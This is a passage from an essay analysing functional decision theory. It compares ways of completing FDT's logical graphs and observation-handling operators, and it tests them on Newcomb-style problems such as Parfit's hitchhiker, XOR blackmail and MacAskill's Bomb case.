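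Casper thought the test also covers cases that Yudkowsky and Soares had left out, such as a predictor who guesses the agent's code from her choices in earlier problems. A commenter replied that their definition already covers this predictor, because the agent's earlier choices depended on the same decision procedure. In a follow-up example, the predictor looks at the agent's last 100 games and predicts "one box" if she took one box in more than half of them. The graph then has arrows from her function to each earlier choice, and from those choices to the prediction. Casper later accepted that the definition he had criticized was probably closer to MacAskill's than to Yudkowsky and Soares's.

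Another commenter on Casper's essay objected that an FDT agent chooses only the outputs of the algorithm she already has, not the algorithm itself. The difference matters if someone cares how the agent decides as well as what she decides. The commenter imagined a being called Alpha, who rewards only programs that choose by taking the first option in alphabetical order, and punishes programs that reach the same choice in another way. A designer should install the alphabetical program. But according to the commenter, having this program would be useful but not rational, and the FDT agent should not count it among her options.

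Casper's test is an ordinary causal test, because designers really can install different programs. It therefore has the same limits as Kocurek's varying reading of "my algorithm", and an agent who relies on it defects against a twin she shares no history with.

### Where the values come from

In the debate about Casper's definition, one critic made the more basic complaint that a logical graph has no procedure for generating the truth values of mathematical statements. The sum of 6288 and 1048 is 7336 regardless of which arrows the graph contains. In Pearl's framework, a causal graph does come with a way to generate the values of its variables. One starts with the variables that no arrow enters, and calculates each of the others from the variables that point to it. Cheryl's graph, for example, generates a series of days and determines for each one whether she has the deficiency, whether she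 eats a banana and whether she gets a migraine. If the proportions of these days don't match her diary, the graph is wrong.

The critic thought the graph would be easy to derive for the steps of an actual computation, because each step gets its value from earlier ones. But supporters of FDT usually want a prediction to depend on the agent's function even when the predictor proves what the agent's program will output without running it. The steps of such a proof can be completely different from the steps of the program.

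The independence test in *Operationalizing FDT* partly answers this complaint, because the agent's earlier probabilities can replace Cheryl's diary. If they don't match the graph, the agent has to revise the graph. However, these probabilities reflect what the agent was unsure about, so two agents who learned the same mathematics in a different order could arrive at different graphs.

A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argued that causal graphs have almost the same problem as logical graphs, because Pearl explains causation in terms of interventions, and it is hard to say what an intervention fundamentally is without mentioning causation. That may be true, but people can test a causal claim without defining intervention. For example, someone can test whether wet pavement causes rain by pouring water on the pavement and checking whether it rains.

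According to MacDermott and colleagues, a modeller must specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. These two operations determine a probability distribution for every combination of interventions, and the graph's arrows must be consistent with those distributions.

Their mechanised causal graphs give every ordinary variable an extra parent, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of the agent's act is her decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from her decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction, and another runs from that mechanism to the prediction. The graph no longer needs a separate node for her predisposition. It recovers the connection that Yudkowsky and Soares drew, and an experimenter could check that connection because it is physical.

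MacDermott and colleagues also propose, as a general principle for drawing such graphs, that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule and not on her decision. Suppose that both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B if she predicts that the agent will take only that box. An agent could follow the rule "take only box B if it is empty, and both boxes if it is full". She would then do the opposite of whatever was predicted, so no predictor could be accurate about her decision. An arrow from the act to the prediction would complete a loop, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before she acts. An arrow from the rule to the prediction creates no loop, and the predictor can forecast what the agent would do on seeing box B full.

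The principle specifies where an arrow to a prediction should start, but not whether something counts as a prediction of the agent or how to treat a twin. For twins, MacDermott and colleagues draw an arrow from one decision rule to the other. They mention the option of letting the two rules cause each other, but choose to draw the graph from one agent's point of view.

### Searching for processes that match

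The decision theory in *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* has no logical graph. The agent looks for processes that match her own decision process up to relabelling, and then calculates what she could gain if her choice also set their outputs. This gives her an explicit rule for what changes. If f is the function she is considering for herself, and φ is the relabelling that translates her inputs and outputs into those of the other process, then the other process computes

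φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹.

It translates its input into her terms, applies her function, and translates the result back. For example, if a simulation prints "B" where she would say "one box", then setting her output to "one box" sets the printout to "B".

The agent finds these matches in the ordinary ways people judge that two things do the same job. An exact copy needs hardly any checking. The same code on another machine should behave the same way unless the hardware is faulty or the timing differs. Two chess programs with different code might always choose the same move. A match can also be partial. For example, two negotiators from the same culture may respond alike to a very low offer but have little else in common.

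If the predictor simulates the agent, the simulation matches her decision process, so this search recovers the published Newcomb graph and she takes one box. If the predictor checks a gene instead, she finds no match, because she would have to see the gene change with her decision to establish one. She therefore takes both boxes, and she also smokes in the lesion problem. She can reach all these conclusions from ordinary evidence, without a theory of impossible suppositions.

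But she might miss a match that exists. The essay accepts that agents who are better at finding matches may correctly choose differently from worse ones. An agent who assumed she could always find a match would sometimes contradict herself, because someone could construct a process that matches hers only if she fails to find the match. The method also fails against a predictor who rewards her for choosing the option she ranks second. Like Alpha, this predictor responds to how she reaches her decision, but the relabelling covers only her inputs and outputs.

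The recommendation is least clear when the predictor is a perceptive human. The essay grants that the agent's decision process is really connected to the predictor's gut feeling, but concludes that the agent should usually take both boxes. This is hard to reconcile with the procedure. If she otherwise expects box B to be empty, the procedure recommends taking one box whenever the chance of a match is above 0.1%. To justify taking both, she would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the gut feeling does not track her decision, and the essay does not explain how she could be.

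## How the recommendations change with the way the gap is filled

A completion is any proposal that supplies what equation (4) leaves out, either by specifying the logical graph or by computing hypotheticals without one. Applying different completions to the same decision problem shows how much the recommendation depends on the completion. Even people who agree on the graph still have to decide how the agent should treat what she has already observed.

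### The condition in the transparent Newcomb formula

Equation (4) does not condition on the agent's observations. But when Yudkowsky and Soares write out the quantity that Fiona should maximize on seeing box B full in transparent Newcomb, they include the observation as a condition:

E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, full) = a), OBS = full).

Their sum leaves out the condition and includes cases in which Fiona finds box B empty, so they get about $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

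Suppose somebody programmed the printed formula literally. If Fiona sets her output to "two boxes", there is a 1% chance that the box is full. Conditioning on a full box discards the other 99% and rescales what remains:

one box: (0.99 × $1,000,000) / 0.99 = $1,000,000

two boxes: (0.01 × $1,001,000) / 0.01 = $1,001,000

Fiona now takes both boxes. Her figures match those Yudkowsky and Soares give for Carl and Eve. The graph still has an arrow from her function to the prediction, but the arrow affects only her chance of finding the box full, and conditioning divides that chance out.

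If the predictor never erred, the second line would be 0 divided by 0. Yudkowsky and Soares have EDT agents ignore any option with a probability of 0. If Fiona did the same, she would take one box against a perfect predictor but both boxes against a predictor that errs once in a trillion cases.

The condition is almost certainly a slip, since the text around it explains that Fiona does not condition on what she sees. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she shouldn't, because an agent who conditions would want to bind herself in advance to taking one box, and an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what box B contained. They think a rational agent should need neither. But these reasons concern how an agent should treat observations, and someone could accept the published graph without accepting them.

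### Four versions of the do operator

*Operationalizing FDT* treats how to handle observations as an open choice and tests the options on a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a ride to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The agent must decide whether to pay once she is safely in the city.

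If being left in the desert counts as 0, the expected values before the driver decides are

pay: 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010

refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Once the agent is in the city, she has $999,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem equivalent to transparent Newcomb. The payoffs support this, because subtracting $1,000 from every payoff in transparent Newcomb gives the hitchhiker's payoffs, provided that an agent who finds box B empty takes the $1,000.

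The hitchhiker's graph also needs the assumption, which Yudkowsky and Soares make, that the agent can foresee what she would do in the city. The driver can detect lies but not future behaviour, so the driver's judgement depends on what the agent would do only if the agent can foresee it. An agent who sincerely but wrongly expected to pay would get the ride and keep her $1,000.

An agent who uses the ordinary do operator on a causal graph has not yet observed anything downstream of her action, because its effects are still in the future. But in a logical graph, "I am in the city" lies downstream of "my algorithm pays", and the hitchhiker has already observed it. She can take this observation into account when she evaluates her options, or ignore it. She can also either cut the arrows into her function's output, as the ordinary do operator does, or leave them in place, so there are four possible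 operators.

| Operator | Parfit's hitchhiker | XOR blackmail by letter | Logical XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows, remember observations | Refuses | Pays | Keeps the $10 |
| Cut incoming arrows, forget downstream observations | Pays | Refuses | Keeps the $10 |
| Leave arrows, remember observations (EDT) | Refuses | Pays | Burns the $10 |
| Leave arrows, forget downstream observations | Pays | Refuses | Burns the $10 |

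*Operationalizing FDT* gives all four answers for the hitchhiker. For logical XOR blackmail, it gives only the answers that the two forgetting operators produce. The remaining answers follow from applying the same steps.

In the hitchhiker problem, the recommendation depends only on whether the agent forgets that she is in the city. If she remembers, she compares $999,000 for paying with $1,000,000 for refusing, so she refuses. If she forgets, the figures are $989,010 for paying and $10,000 for refusing, so she pays. Equation (4) gives the same result here as cutting and forgetting, while the formula with the stray condition corresponds to cutting and remembering.

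Cutting and remembering does even worse in ordinary XOR blackmail, where the letter arrives only if the agent will pay and has no termites, or won't pay and has them. An agent who remembers the letter while varying her output infers that if she pays, she has no termites. She therefore pays, as Eve does, while even Carl refuses. If Yudkowsky and Soares had used their printed formula throughout, Fiona would have done no better than Carl in transparent Newcomb and worse than him in XOR blackmail.

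In the logical version of XOR blackmail, no one sends a letter. Early in life, the agent finds a proof that exactly one of two things is true: she will die soon, or she will set fire to $10. Burning the money is not upstream of her death. Suppose that she values her life at $1,000,000 and had put her chance of dying soon at d. If she leaves the incoming arrows in place, she treats her choice as evidence:

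burn: −$10

keep: −$1,000,000

If she cuts them, her chance of dying is the same whichever she does:

burn: −d × $1,000,000 − $10

keep: −d × $1,000,000

So the two forgetting operators, which agree about the driver and the letter, disagree about the $10.

This result still depends on the graph. An agent who forgets downstream facts burns the money only if the link between burning and dying runs through something upstream of her choice. If someone instead drew the proven statement as a separate node, downstream of both the burning and the death, it would play the same part as the letter, and the answers would match the letter's column in the table. An agent who leaves the arrows in place and forgets downstream facts would keep her $10, and one who cuts the arrows and remembers those facts would burn it.

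*Operationalizing FDT* doubts that anyone could be in this situation, because it is hard to see how an agent could prove such a statement by logic alone if burning the money had no bearing on her death. The paper also leaves open the choice between the two forgetting operators. One consideration is that an agent who leaves the arrows in place seems more likely to cooperate with distant agents who merely reason similarly.

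Later in the essay, the author adds a rule that the agent should never update on observations. An agent who takes credit for the choices of all her copies, and also treats her own existence as evidence that there are many of them, would count the copies twice. Under this rule, "I am in the city" never counts as evidence, so all four operators would recommend paying the driver. Forgetting would then matter only for facts the agent has worked out by reasoning.

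The rule does not settle every problem of that kind. In a logical version of counterfactual mugging, the predictor replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of π is odd. Before the agent works out the digit, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, as with the coin. Afterwards, she knows that paying will cost her $100 and gain her nothing. The digit isn't downstream of her function, so none of the four operators removes it from her knowledge. As the essay acknowledges, she refuses to pay unless she has separately committed to acting on her earlier uncertainty.

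### What the simulated agent saw

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT also depends on a detail that the logical graph would have to include. In his Bomb case, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. The predictor errs once in 10²⁴ cases. She left a note saying that she predicted "right" and therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

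MacAskill thinks the agent should obviously pay the $100, but that FDT tells her to take the bomb. A commenter on his post pointed out that he does not specify what the simulated agent saw. The graph needs one node for the agent's output when she sees a bomb and another for her output when she sees none, and the prediction depends on whichever output the simulation tested.

Suppose first that the simulated agent saw a bomb. If the real agent's output on seeing a bomb is "left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and left the box empty, so the agent can take it for free. If her output is "right", the predictor almost certainly planted the bomb, and the agent pays $100. Let L be the loss from burning to death, in dollars. The expected losses are

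left: 10⁻²⁴ × L

right: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100

FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb unless L is above about $10²⁶. At the $1,000,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares usually assign to survival, the expected loss from taking that box is a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. The agent can't avoid this recommendation by treating her death as infinitely bad, because Yudkowsky and Soares require expected utilities to be finite.

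Now suppose that the simulated agent saw no bomb. An agent who sees two harmless boxes takes the free one, so the predictor almost certainly predicted "left" and planted nothing. A real agent who sees a bomb has therefore met the one predictor in 10²⁴ who erred. Her output on seeing a bomb had no influence on the prediction, and it matters only in this rare case:

left: 10⁻²⁴ × L

right: 10⁻²⁴ × $100

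FDT now recommends paying the fee, as CDT and EDT do, provided the graph doesn't tie the agent's output on seeing a bomb to its output on seeing none. If it did, an agent who took the right box on seeing a bomb would also take it on seeing none. The predictor would then have planted the bomb in nearly every case, and FDT would again recommend "left". Tying the outputs would be a bad way to model an agent who can tell a bomb from an empty box, but equation (4) allows it.

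*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* explains why the ambiguity arises. The predictor can write an informative note only after the simulation has finished, so she can't simply have shown the simulated agent whatever the real agent would see. She must have asked what the agent would do in a scene that might never occur. If that scene included the note and the bomb, the case resembles ransomware, which works like mechanical blackmail. A company that never pays is rarely attacked, but it suffers badly when the hacker misjudges it.

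In the July 2026 essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied removes the ambiguity by stating that the predictor forecast what the agent would do in exactly this situation, seeing a bomb in the left box. Schmied also drops the simulation as unnecessary and replaces the fee with a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up. FDT then clearly recommends the lethal box. Schmied accepts this and presents the choice as keeping a general commitment, made in advance, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to.

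Removing the simulation could matter to someone who argues for going left on grounds other than FDT's. One of MacAskill's commenters argued that an agent whose simulation sees the bomb should go left, because she is almost certainly the simulation herself, but that she should pay to go right if the predictor does not simulate her. An FDT agent whose graph has an arrow from her output to the prediction goes left whether or not the predictor simulates her.

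The commenter who raised the ambiguity doubted that even the simulation should persuade everyone to go left. Someone who cares only about herself might reason that if she is the simulation, her choice won't matter to her, and if she is real, going left will kill her. UDT can't represent this preference, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". So the answer can still depend on what the agent is allowed to care about, even with the graph and the handling of observations fixed.

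The agent in *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* is also more likely to pay. Let m again be her probability that the predictor's process matches hers. If it doesn't, she expects the bomb to be where she sees it. If she values her life at $1,000,000, going left costs her (1 − m) × $1,000,000 on average, so she goes left rather than pay $100 only if she is more than 99.99% sure of the match. The essay says it expects an FDT agent to go left, but by its own procedure, an agent with even a one-in-a-thousand doubt about the match should pay.

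### Bomb and the hitchhiker together

Bomb is easier to judge with smaller stakes. Another commenter objected that most people would refuse $100 for a one-in-10²⁴ chance of burning to death, which says more about how people handle tiny probabilities than about FDT. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the error rate. If the simulated agent saw the fine and the predictor errs 1% of the time, the expected losses are

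left: 0.01 × $1,000 = $10

right: 0.99 × $100 = $99

FDT recommends the box with the fine, and would do so for any error rate below 1 in 11. Like the hitchhiker in the city, an agent who follows this advice knowingly gives up money she could keep.

The four operators treat the two problems alike. If the simulated agent saw the bomb, then the bomb's presence lies downstream of the agent's output, just as the hitchhiker's arrival in the city does. An agent who forgets downstream observations pays the driver and takes the box with the bomb, while one who remembers them refuses to pay the driver and pays $100 to avoid the bomb. None of the four operators recommends making both payments unless the agent values her life at more than about $10²⁶.

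MacAskill holds that an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the best option, so he would reject the operators that forget. One commenter answered that this principle also implies that the hitchhiker should not pay, and doubted it for that reason. MacAskill proposes assessing acts and dispositions separately, so that the hitchhiker would be right to become someone who pays even though paying would be the wrong act.

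Demski compared the agent facing the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. Demski also pointed out that the recommendation doesn't require exotic counterfactuals, because an ordinary game tree gives the same answer if the problem includes the predictor's original chance of error. This seems right when the simulated agent saw the bomb, so MacAskill's objection to taking the bomb is mainly an objection to evaluating choices by the agent's prior beliefs, and a better account of logical dependence would not answer it.

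Bentham's Bulldog makes the same objection with a case that avoids the ambiguity. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor wakes the agent only if it predicts that she will cut off her own leg thirty years later. The predictions are 99.9% accurate. The prediction clearly depends on what the agent would do after thirty years awake. FDT recommends cutting off the leg unless losing it would be almost as bad as never waking up.

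### Which recommendations hold

EDT, CDT and FDT agree in most everyday choices, so how the gap is filled makes no difference to the recommendation in those cases.

Among the problems with predictors, the most stable recommendation is to take one box when box B is opaque and the predictor simulates the agent. The published graph gives this answer, as do all four operators, the search for proofs and the search for matching processes. An agent who supposes that she runs a different algorithm also takes one box, provided she imagines that she already had it when the predictor examined her. But the recommendation fails if the graph's arrow runs from the prediction to the function, and a test of conditional independence can't always rule out such a graph. The recommendation to pay the $100 in Bomb is about as stable if the simulated agent saw no bomb.

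The recommendations that most sharply distinguish FDT from its rivals vary more with how the gap is filled. FDT's advice on paying the driver, leaving box A behind when both boxes are full, and taking a visible bomb depends on whether the agent forgets what she has observed. Its advice on burning the $10 depends on whether she cuts the incoming arrows. Its advice on cooperating with a twin who shares no history with her, and on having children in Procreation, depends on whether she supposes that her function has a different output or that she has a different function.

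### Choosing a completion for its answers

*Operationalizing FDT* chooses between operators partly by what they recommend. Its author reasons that if we want the hitchhiker to pay, the operator has to forget downstream observations. Demski similarly welcomed MacAskill's hard cases as extra requirements for an account of logical counterfactuals rather than objections to the project. This is a reasonable way to design a theory, but the recommendation to pay the driver can't then count as evidence for it, because its designers would have discarded any version that recommended refusing.

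A commenter on *Operationalizing FDT* pointed out that the author wants a decision theory to give the right answers for the right reasons, yet compares theories largely by whether their answers seem right. The commenter thought it would be better to start by asking what it means for a decision to have good consequences. One could reply that the answers are evidence about which reasons are right, but the strength of that evidence depends on how far we can trust intuitions about cases. Yudkowsky and Soares distrust those intuitions here, noting that some philosophers think the hitchhiker should pay but would take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, although the two problems are equivalent.

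A completion can still gain support from cases that played no part in choosing it. Bomb is such a case for the operators that forget, which recommend taking a bomb when the simulated agent saw one. MacAskill regards this as a failure and Demski doesn't, but nobody chose the operators to produce that recommendation.

Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a single rule that recommends both taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem. Such a rule would be an achievement, since Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent can't consistently do both. But Yudkowsky and Soares draw a new graph for each problem, so the recommendations depend partly on their judgement. If one procedure produced all the graphs, the recommendations would be evidence for that procedure.

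Yudkowsky and Soares would rather judge decision theories by how well agents do than by intuition. Comparing agents' outcomes alone isn't enough, since people who refrain from smoking in the lesion problem live longer, and no supporter of FDT thinks this is a reason to refrain. A fairer comparison would assign decision rules to agents at random before each problem begins. Hitchhikers assigned to pay would then average $989,010, and those assigned to refuse would average $10,000. Smokers would be no more likely to get cancer than anyone else. MacAskill could still object to counting from before the driver's decision, since refusing is $1,000 better for anyone already in the city. But the comparison doesn't rely on a logical graph, so it isn't circular.

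However, its results would support updateless CDT just as much as FDT, because they reflect only the physical effects of having one rule or another. The two theories disagree about the twin with no shared history. Giving one twin a new rule leaves the other's unchanged, so a twin given a rule to defect earns $1,000 more, whatever the other does. If an experimenter instead gave both twins the same rule, cooperators would do better, but choosing this design already assumes that the two rules should change together.
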